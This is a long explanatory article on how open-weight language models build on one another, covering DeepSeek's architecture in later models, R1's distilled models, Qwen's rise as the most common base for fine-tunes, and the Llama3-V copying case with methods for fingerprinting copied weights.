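Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion for each token, close to V3's figures. According to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), Mistral adopted the DeepSeek-V3 architecture but made the experts larger and fewer, which helps the model run faster. In its announcement, Mistral called the model its first mixture-of-experts model since "the seminal Mixtral series". This description presents the model as a continuation of Mistral's own work, and a reader would not guess how much of the layout came from DeepSeek.

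Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University disclosed much more about GLM-5, which they released in February 2026. Their previous models had used grouped-query attention, so they could compare it with latent attention. *GLM-5* (2026) gives the results, in percent. RACE tests reading comprehension, and BBH tests reasoning on a collection of difficult tasks.

| Attention | RACE | BBH | GSM8k | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
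| Grouped-query, 2,048 numbers cached | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| Latent, 576 numbers cached | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| Latent, with Zhipu's changes | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

DeepSeek's version of attention did worse than grouped-query attention on all four tests when Zhipu trained it with Muon. Zhipu recovered most of the loss by letting Muon adjust each head's tables separately. It also used a third fewer heads and made each one wider. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit one Nvidia chip, the H800, whereas GLM-5 was meant to run on seven kinds of Chinese chip as well. Zhipu says the result matches grouped-query attention, though it is still about two points behind on BBH and HumanEval. The memory saving may well be worth the lower scores.

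GLM-5 also uses a later DeepSeek invention, sparse attention, in which a small extra component picks out the earlier tokens that seem relevant and the model ignores the rest. Like DeepSeek, Zhipu added it to an already trained model. Zhipu trained the component alone for 1,000 steps and then the whole model on 20 billion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion. Zhipu reports that sparse attention cuts the computation for attention in long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

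The GLM team calls the method "lossless by construction", but its results don't quite support that. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one question-answering test and fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another.

By the summer of 2026, developers were combining ideas from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Like V3, A.X K2 from the South Korean company SK Telecom has 61 layers, lists of 7,168 numbers, and one shared expert plus 256 others, of which it uses eight. But the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cites Moonshot's experiments as the reason for its 64 heads.

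### Partial departures in 2026

Moonshot has since moved some way from DeepSeek's design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion weights, built on the company's own Kimi Delta Attention. A layer of this kind keeps a fixed-size running summary and updates it after every token, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. But such summaries are less precise when the model has to retrieve a particular detail.

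K3 therefore combines the two. Its model card lists 69 layers of the new kind and 24 that still use a form of latent attention. Those 24 have no RoPE, so they store only the 512 compressed numbers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the resulting cache at 22.9 gibibytes for a million tokens. V3's layout would need about 65 gibibytes for the same number.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-5 | Kimi K3 |
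|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (billions) | 671 | 1,040 | 744 | 2,800 |
| Weights used per token (billions) | 37 | 32.6 | 40 | 104 |
| Experts per layer, not counting shared ones | 256 | 384 | 256 | 896 |
| Of these, used per token | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Layers with latent attention | All | All | All | 24 of 93 |

Some of DeepSeek's competitors never adopted latent attention. In Raschka's comparison of models from early 2026, MiniMax M2.5 uses ordinary grouped-query attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 combines a variant of grouped-query attention with a method like K3's. But Ant Group's Ling 2.5 does use latent attention, together with another fixed-size method.

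DeepSeek's small experts have spread further. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) includes them in the most common design for large mixture-of-experts models, with shared experts optional. Trinity Large, from the US start-up Arcee AI, has what Raschka calls "a DeepSeek-like MoE", though with somewhat larger experts. K3 has more experts than any of these models.

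### R1's distilled models

DeepSeek also built directly on other companies' weights. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning. Few people could run a 671-billion-weight model, so DeepSeek trained six smaller models from other companies to reason in the same way.

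The team fine-tuned four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and did not use reinforcement learning on them. About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems, with bad answers filtered out, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. The scores are the percentages of problems each model solved on its first attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American school students, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

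| Starting weights | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1's examples | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1's examples | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1's examples | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1's examples | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1's examples | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
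| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (R1 itself) | Full R1 training | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Even the smallest of the six did better on the same AIME problems than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3 percent. On the science questions, which depend more on knowledge, the smallest model was far behind GPT-4o's 49.9 percent.

In 2023, Berkeley researchers who trained LLaMA on ChatGPT's conversations found that the model picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. With DeepSeek's examples, the ability clearly transferred. There were more of them, they showed the working as well as the answer, and they focused on the kind of problem in the tests. The base models, made by Alibaba and Meta, were also much stronger, so those companies deserve part of the credit.

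To test whether a smaller model could learn to reason without R1's help, the researchers trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0 percent on AIME, while the same model trained on R1's examples instead scored 72.6 percent. They concluded that distillation was more effective and cheaper for small models. That holds for whoever trains the small model, but only after someone has paid for reinforcement learning on the large one. The experiment tested only one base model and one training recipe, so a better recipe might have narrowed the gap.

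DeepSeek identified the original model in each distilled model's name, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The four Qwen models came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require this. Meta's licences require "Llama" at the beginning of the name, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has it near the end. DeepSeek credited Llama prominently but didn't comply with the clause, unless Meta had agreed to an exception.

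### LeCun's claim and the charge of free riding

R1 made DeepSeek famous within days, and people in the US began to ask whether China had overtaken them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on social media that open models were overtaking closed ones. "DeepSeek has profited from open research and open source", he wrote, giving Meta's PyTorch and Llama as examples. He added that DeepSeek had come up with new ideas, and that everyone could now profit from them in turn.

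DeepSeek says its first models followed LLaMA's design, and two of the R1 distillations started from Llama's weights. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict an extra token at each position, a technique it took from a 2024 paper by Meta researchers. In a trial with a large model, the technique raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 percent.

Llama explains less of V3's design. The parts that V3's layers still share with Llama's, such as RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE, came from researchers outside Meta. V3's mixture-of-experts layers build on work at Google and elsewhere, and DeepSeek developed latent attention itself. DeepSeek owes much more to open research as a whole than to Llama. Dai and colleagues trained their models with High-Flyer's own software, but that software combined several published methods for dividing a model among many chips. They made their tokenizer with Hugging Face's tools.

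DeepSeek benefited from research that others had paid for, as everyone who builds on published work does to some extent, including Meta when it made LLaMA. Calling this free riding, a harsher version of LeCun's point, would be fair only if DeepSeek had given little back or avoided the expensive work. But the final training of V3 alone took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek then released the weights and described the design in enough detail for Moonshot and others to reuse it.

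DeepSeek published its architecture but described its training text only in outline and did not release it. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If true, that would be a different kind of free riding, unrelated to the published architecture.

### Mensch and Mistral's influence

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, took a similar view to LeCun's in a March 2025 interview with the Wall Street Journal. He described open source as companies "building on top of one another", according to PYMNTS's *Mistral AI CEO Arthur Mensch*. He also promised that Mistral's next models would outperform DeepSeek's latest.

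The general remark is clearly right, and Mistral is a good example. The company had retrained Llama 2 to make the model that leaked as Miqu, and nine months after the interview it released a model with DeepSeek's architecture.

It's harder to show that DeepSeek built on Mistral. In December 2023, Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture of experts with eight experts per layer. Mixtral showed many developers that an open model of this type could compete with much larger ones, which may have encouraged DeepSeek. But *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) dates both companies' papers on the method to January 2024 and traces the method's use in Transformers back to GShard in 2020. Before its paper came out, DeepSeek had run a long series of small experiments and trained a 16-billion-weight model on 2 trillion tokens. That work probably began before Mixtral appeared.

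The designs also differ in the features that later mattered most. Mixtral has a few large experts and no shared ones, the arrangement Dai and colleagues set out to improve. They measured their progress against GShard, and the V3 report also contrasts its experts with GShard's. Mixtral uses grouped-query attention, so latent attention can't have come from it either. When Mistral returned to mixtures of experts with Large 3, it chose DeepSeek's arrangement over Mixtral's.

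## Qwen replaces Llama as the most common base model

DeepSeek's design spread to other laboratories, but few developers fine-tune DeepSeek's weights. Most developers who fine-tune a model now start from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In January 2024, Qwen was the base for 1 percent of the new fine-tunes and adapters on Hugging Face. By February 2026, its share was 69 percent, and Meta's had fallen to 11 percent.

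### When Qwen overtook Llama

These figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which follows about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. Mistral led first, with 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta took over with Llama 3 and peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, a month after it released Llama 3.1. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September and began to take developers from both Mistral and Meta.

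It's hard to say exactly when Qwen passed Llama as a base. Lambert and Brand put it as early as June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's jump to spam. Meta then had its strongest lead in derivatives in the second half of the year. From May 2025 Qwen consistently had at least 40 percent of derivatives, so the lasting change probably came between the autumn of 2024 and the following spring.

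Qwen overtook Llama more clearly in downloads. At the start of September 2025, people had downloaded Qwen models 325.4 million times and Llama models 323.7 million times. By March 2026, the totals were 942.1 million for Qwen and 476.0 million for Llama.

Models from Chinese developers were the base for 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. If Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69 percent, then DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese developers shared about one percentage point, so China's lead came almost entirely from Alibaba.

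Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated software test may download the same small model every day. Small models account for much of Qwen's total. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models of Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found a similar result in December with only five Qwen models.

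Qwen looks less dominant on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In January 2026, DeepSeek models processed 31.1 percent of the tokens handled by the ten most-used open models there, and models from Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, processed 27.2 percent. Meta's share of the top-ten total had fallen from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, because no Llama model still ranked among the ten.

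### Why the derivative counts differ

Hugging Face publishes its own, much larger counts, and Alibaba's are larger still.

| Date | Source of the count | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Hugging Face, spring report | Over 113,000 |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face, every model tagged "Qwen" | Over 200,000 |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face, summer report | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Over 300,000 |
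| November 2026 | Hugging Face, fall report | Over 170,000 |

The spring report from Hugging Face (2026) gives both March figures. The summer report came out on 14 August, and Constellation Research quotes its finding that Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama and 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models. Google was second with 82,506 derivatives. The fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out on 30 November, and *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fall report's figure for Qwen. Alibaba's number comes from a statement emailed to Fortune (2026), which doesn't define a derivative. The number may be based on a broad definition, such as every model with a Qwen tag.

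Hugging Face's 151,448 is a running total, whereas Lambert and Brand's 69 percent is a share of one month's new models. The total changes slowly because it still includes all the Llama fine-tunes from 2023 and 2024. This may partly explain why Qwen leads Llama by 4.7 to one in Hugging Face's total but by more than six to one in Lambert and Brand's figures for new models.

Lambert and Brand also leave out many uploads. They count a model only if its page names a base model on their list and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that merely repackage a model to run on a personal computer, such as those in GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses. Hugging Face's total apparently includes such copies. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the summer report found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of which came from the Qwen team. If the total includes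 all 28,531, they make up about 19 percent of it.

If one developer fine-tunes a Qwen model for legal work and ten hobbyists convert the original model to GGUF, Hugging Face's total could rise by eleven, but Lambert and Brand would count only the legal model. Their method is better for studying which weights developers choose to train further, while Hugging Face's is better for measuring overall activity around a model.

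Both methods depend on uploaders filling in the base-model field, which is less reliable when they start from an intermediary's copy. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report, ahead of Meta. Many of those copies are of Qwen models. Developers who start from one may name Unsloth as their source, so Alibaba's count could understate how many models are built on its weights.

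### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), three researchers at Cornell and McGill universities, used the same base-model field to draw family trees for all of Hugging Face. Their paper, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, draws on the records of 1.86 million models of every kind, including image models. One modest tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 descendants across five generations. Developers made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantizing. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own.

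Laufer and colleagues wanted to know how closely related models resemble each other. They didn't compare weights. Instead they took each model's metadata, the short record that lists things like its licence, languages and task, and turned it into a list of numbers, one for each term. Rare terms count for more, since two models that share an unusual tag are more alike than two that both list English. The similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is

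$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. For this comparison, the researchers used only fine-tunes, leaving out merges, adapters and quantized copies.

Models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. Asexual reproduction with small random mutations should produce the opposite result, because each sibling would drift from the parent in a different direction.

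The siblings here tend to change in the same direction. Suppose Larch, the invented model from earlier, has the tags "French" and "English", and two developers each fine-tune it for English chat. Both fine-tunes drop "French" and add "chat". If every term counts equally, each fine-tune has a similarity of 0.5 to Larch and 1 to the other fine-tune.

Some of this resemblance probably comes from the tools developers use. Laufer and colleagues found that the descriptions on models' pages get shorter from parent to child and increasingly use templates or automatically generated text. If two developers use the same training program, it may fill in the same tags for both. The result is about how people label and adapt models, and doesn't show that the siblings' weights are similar. The method also couldn't detect a copied model if the developer wrote a different page for it.

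Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive down the tree. For example, models with a Llama 3 licence are usually upstream of models with an Apache 2.0 licence. They call this counterintuitive, because a fine-tune's developer normally can't remove the conditions of the parent model's licence. They suggest that developers' preference for open licences outweighs the pressure to comply with the original terms.

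A wrong licence label can mislead everyone who later builds on the model. A company that downloads a Llama derivative marked Apache 2.0 may not realise that Meta's licence requires "Llama" in the name of any model it builds from that derivative. A developer who builds on a Qwen model released under Apache 2.0 can use the same licence for the derivative without misleading anyone.

### Who gets the credit for a download

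Derivatives also make it harder to measure concentration. When someone downloads a fine-tune of Qwen, a researcher can credit the download to the person who uploaded the fine-tune or to the company that trained the base model. Longpre and colleagues used each method for some of their analysis. They had Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted each user at most once a day per model. Their main results include only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because old models that software fetches automatically would otherwise dominate the counts.

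Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4 percent, went to an account that repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program. DeepSeek had 9.6 percent and Alibaba's Qwen only 4.6 percent. Each download is counted toward the account that uploaded the model, so these shares understate how much people rely on Qwen's weights.

To measure concentration, Longpre and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

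$$H=\sum_i s_i^2.$$

If four developers have a quarter of the downloads each, $H$ is 0.25. If one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, $H$ is 0.52. By this measure, concentration was highest before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. It then fell sharply as hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Even when the researchers credited downloads to the developers of the base models, developers outside the top 20 increased their share of downloads from 20 percent to more than half.

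That seems to conflict with Qwen's dominance, but Longpre and colleagues' data cover every kind of model and end in August 2025, just before Qwen passed Llama in downloads. They also warned that DeepSeek and Qwen might bring a new consolidation. The index for new language-model derivatives in February 2026 would support that warning, because Qwen's 69 percent share alone contributes 0.48. Many more people now adapt and distribute language models, but most start from one company's weights.

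### Sizes, release pace and licences

Most developers want small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Alibaba supplies unusually many models of that size. Its Qwen3 family alone has 66 models, the smallest with 0.6 billion weights. Of the ten most downloaded models with 1 to 5 billion weights, seven are Qwen models and three are Llama models. DeepSeek has the largest share of downloads among models with more than 250 billion weights, but few people can afford to fine-tune models of that size.

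Alibaba also kept releasing new versions. It followed Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 in April 2025, an update that summer, Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B in August. Regular releases matter because interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. They also let developers reuse their tools and training recipes with each new generation, much as they had with Llama.

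Licences probably helped too. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the summer report's figures for models with more than 20 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026. Of the 178 Chinese models, 59 percent used Apache 2.0 and 22 percent used MIT. Only 29 percent of the American models used either licence, while 41 percent had custom terms and 30 percent had no stated licence.

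Qwen's steady supply of good models in convenient sizes seems to have mattered more than its permissive licence. Mistral 7B also came with Apache 2.0, but the European share of new derivatives, which was mostly Mistral's, fell from 58 percent in January 2024 to 4 percent two years later. Llama took the lead in 2024 despite Meta's licence conditions. Still, Qwen's licence gave developers one less reason to choose Llama.

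The summer report's most quoted claim is that most American open models above 100 billion weights are built on Chinese ones. These models include quantized copies, format conversions and versions adapted to particular chips, as well as fine-tunes. AMD, an American chip company, uploaded many conversions of very large models without making an original one of that size. Converting a Chinese model is useful to AMD's customers, but it doesn't show that AMD couldn't build a model without China. American companies also released large original models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion weights, and Inkling, a 952-billion-weight model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

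### Meta leaves and returns

Alibaba's Qwen replaced Llama partly because Meta released no small Llama 4 model. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and the smaller Llama 4 version had 109 billion weights. Even at four bits per weight, that is about 55 gigabytes, too much for the single professional GPU on which researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA-65B two years earlier. A hobbyist who had been using Llama 3.1-8B had no Llama 4 model of similar size to move to, but could switch to Qwen3-8B.

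No Llama 4 model is among the ten most downloaded in any of the seven size classes that Lambert and Brand list. Older Llama models have stayed much more popular. In May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights, with 152.4 million downloads to the nearest Qwen model's 133.8 million. Roughly a tenth of new derivatives were also still built on Llama, even though hardly any new Llama models had come out.

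In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Developers could keep fine-tuning the old Llama models, but they could no longer assume that Meta would release the weights of its next model.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course again and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights that can be compressed to under 20 gigabytes. Nvidia released a model of similar size, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the next day. Both companies were aiming at people who run models on their own machines, the market where Qwen was strongest.

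Meta licensed Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, without the Llama licences' rules on branding and names. It had asked for the most public credit when its models were the standard choice, but now it needed to win developers back.

By the end of November, Muse Glimmer had been downloaded 1.25 million times and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 2.44 million times, 凤凰网 reports. Those are respectable starts for single models, but the whole Qwen family had 153.6 million downloads in February alone. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, predicts that the United States will slowly regain ground from early 2027.

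### Random rewards and the risk to research

Researchers rely on open models even more than hobbyists do, because they often need to change a model's weights or look inside it. At the latest three main machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to the fall report. If most of those researchers choose the same family, they can mistake a peculiarity of that family for a general fact about language models.

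In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program normally rewards a model's correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced these rewards with useless or misleading ones to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
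| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format, correct or not | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet training Qwen with them produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The same approach mostly failed with Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

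Qwen probably already had the ability, and training merely brought it out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing a computer program that nothing runs, and it tends to do better when it does so. It did this in 65 percent of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterwards, even with useless rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method on how much any answer's probability can change in one step. The limit favours whatever the model already does most often. This helped Qwen because it already tended to write programs, while other models had no equally useful habit to strengthen.

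A team that invented a new reward and tested it only on Qwen could therefore see a large improvement and wrongly credit the reward. The team could avoid this mistake with little extra work by comparing the new reward with a random one and repeating the experiment on another model family.

The experiment covers only mathematics and mostly one generation of models, so it doesn't show that Qwen is a bad base for research or that reinforcement learning never teaches a model anything new. Alibaba hasn't released Qwen's training text, so outsiders can't check directly where the habit came from or whether the model had already seen some of the test problems. They can search OLMo 2's training text, which is public.

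### Government limits on Chinese models

Companies that build on Qwen or DeepSeek also have to consider what the American and Chinese governments might do. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But in October, a US order restricted government procurement from DeepSeek, and it's unclear how far the order applies to derivative models.

Derivatives are a difficult case because a model can be related to DeepSeek in several ways. A rule about DeepSeek's weights would cover an American company's fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3. A rule about who supplied the model might also cover DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from Meta's weights. Only a very broad rule would cover Mistral Large 3, which shares only DeepSeek's architecture.

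The distilled models are also widely downloaded. In Lambert and Brand's list from May 2026, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1 itself. A government buyer would also need to know which model a product was built on, which suppliers don't always disclose.

An order covering only DeepSeek would not affect most derivatives of Chinese models, since they come from Qwen. A rule against all Chinese weights would affect far more of them. Interconnects argues that bans on open models are impossible to implement because training a model somewhat behind the best costs little compared with deploying one widely. If the United States forbade large open models, another country would eventually release them, and Americans would get them with less oversight. This is a good argument against trying to stop the public from downloading a model, but a weaker one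 against a procurement rule, because a government can refuse to buy a product even if everyone else can download it.

China could also restrict the supply of Qwen models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. These terms would not affect existing Qwen models, but Alibaba might need permission for some future ones, and officials could delay or refuse it even under the simplified procedure.

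Alibaba can't withdraw Qwen weights that people have already downloaded, just as Meta couldn't recall the leaked LLaMA files in 2023. The Apache 2.0 license is also irrevocable, so a developer who follows its terms can keep using a Qwen model released under it even if Alibaba regrets the release. Customers who use Qwen through Alibaba's servers don't have this protection, because Alibaba can turn the service off.

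Model weights stay useful long after their release. None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was from that year, and 13 dated from 2022, though automatic downloads inflate their totals. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, a company with a working legal assistant built on Qwen could keep using it, but would miss the next improvement, which its competitors might still get.

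Alibaba could stop releasing open weights for commercial reasons, as Meta did in April 2026. Developers have moved before, from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen within about two years. They can keep their training examples and much of their software when they move, but an adapter made for Qwen is useless with another model's weights, so they have to fine-tune again.

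## Llama3-V and Pangu Pro MoE: testing claims of copied weights

Every count of Qwen's derivatives depends on developers naming the model they started from, and many don't. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face list no parent. If a developer leaves out a parent or denies having one, outsiders have to compare the models themselves. In 2024 they did this with Llama3-V, and two of its three authors soon apologised and withdrew it. A year later an anonymous group did the same with Pangu Pro MoE, and Huawei, which had released the model, denied the accusation of copying.

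### Llama3-V

On 29 May 2024 Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model that can answer questions about images. Sharma and Garg were undergraduates at Stanford, and Aljadery was at the University of Southern California. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, the three claimed the model cost under $500 to train and performed about as well as GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3. A GitHub user called pzc163 then posted a long list of similarities between Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest.

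The most detailed figures come from *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, a secondhand summary by the pseudonymous blogger Java Tech Enthusiast, so they warrant some caution. According to this summary, the two models' code matched line by line except for variable names. The Llama3-V team first replied that their work predated MiniCPM's and that they had reused only a tokenizer from an older MiniCPM model. But the older model's tokenizer files differ from those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and Llama3-V's files appeared to come from the newer model.

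Matching code doesn't prove that anyone copied weights, as the dispute over Yi showed. Similar weights would not have proved it here either. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 was built on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's SigLIP, and the Llama3-V team said they had used both. Two models built on Llama 3 would have a lot in common even if neither team had copied the other.

The pattern of the differences between the two models' weights was more revealing. IT Services Circle's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, another secondhand summary, reports that the differences looked like random noise centred near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Suppose each model's weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, a common setting for random starting weights. If the models were unrelated, their weights would typically differ by √2 × 0.02, or 0.028, which is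 20 times as much. Fine-tuning also leaves small differences, but these shouldn't look like pure noise, because training pushes weights in particular directions. Adding random numbers to MiniCPM's weights would produce this pattern. When critics tried it, the resulting model behaved almost identically to Llama3-V.

A model can perform nearly as well with that much noise added to its weights. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) added noise a tenth as large as the typical weight to the vocabulary table of a small Llama model, and its MMLU score fell only from 54.1 to 53.7 percent.

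The best-known evidence came from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, strips of bamboo with ancient Chinese writing. ModelBest had spent months scanning and labelling the characters, according to *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* (Zhu and Zhao, 2024). Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua computer scientist on the MiniCPM team, said this data had "never been made public". Yet according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Llama3-V could read the slips too, and Liu said "even the error examples are the same".

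According to Java Tech Enthusiast, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer for 87 percent of 1,000 slip images. Llama3-V got 236 wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 46 (1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194). Some characters are hard for any model, which could explain part of the overlap. But both models were right on only 752 images, so to agree on 870 they must have given the same wrong answer about 118 times. Difficulty alone doesn't explain that, because there are many ways to misread a character.

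Llama3-V's similar readings of the bamboo slips don't by themselves show that its team copied MiniCPM's weights, because the team could have distilled MiniCPM by training on its answers. The noise-like differences between the two models' weights make copying much more likely.

Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the two Stanford students, Sharma and Garg, admitted on 2 June that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. The next day they apologised on X for not checking whether the work was original and said they had taken the model down. They said that Aljadery had written the code and that they had mainly helped with promotion. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* adds that they had asked Aljadery for the training code and proof of originality but received no reply. TechNode's *Stanford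 AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) describes the statement as an apology for academic misconduct, but nobody on the team publicly explained how the weights came to match.

ModelBest and Tsinghua had released their model openly, so the students could have built on it and credited it. Three months earlier, the New York Times had used Yi as its example of Chinese dependence on American models. Chinese state media then used Llama3-V to disparage American research culture, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face made the fairer point that the community had been ignoring good Chinese models, and people are less likely to recognise a copy if they have never looked at the original.

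MiniCPM's developers also had a small problem with credit. Meta's licence required them to put "Llama 3" at the beginning of their model's name, and they didn't.

### Comparing weights, activity and outputs

The bamboo slips worked as a fingerprint, a measurable pattern that shows whether two models are related, although nobody had prepared them as a test. Researchers have since developed many fingerprints that don't depend on a developer happening to have suitable private data.

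The simplest kind of test compares weights directly. A researcher treats the numbers in a table of weights as one long vector and computes its cosine similarity with the vector from the same table in another model. Fine-tuning barely changes the vector's direction, so the similarity between a model and its fine-tuned copy stays close to 1. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a copy of Mistral 7B, compressed to about four bits per weight, with the original and got a similarity of 0.998. With an unrelated model of the same shape, they got 0.003. They read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file, because a sample of the numbers is enough. Other tests, including one used by critics of the South Korean model Solar Open, use the small tables from the normalisation steps.

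Zhu and colleagues had to allow for copiers who shuffle a model's units, and Zhang and Goldstein also try to undo rotations that leave its output unchanged. They take the two models' vocabulary tables, keep the tokens that both have, and find the rotation that best turns one table into the other. For unrelated models, this rotation should look random. If one model descends from the other, it should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering of the columns. They measure that closeness with a number $c$, which is at most the number of columns $n$, and estimate the probability of a match by chance as

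$$p\approx n!\;e^{-c^2/2}.$$

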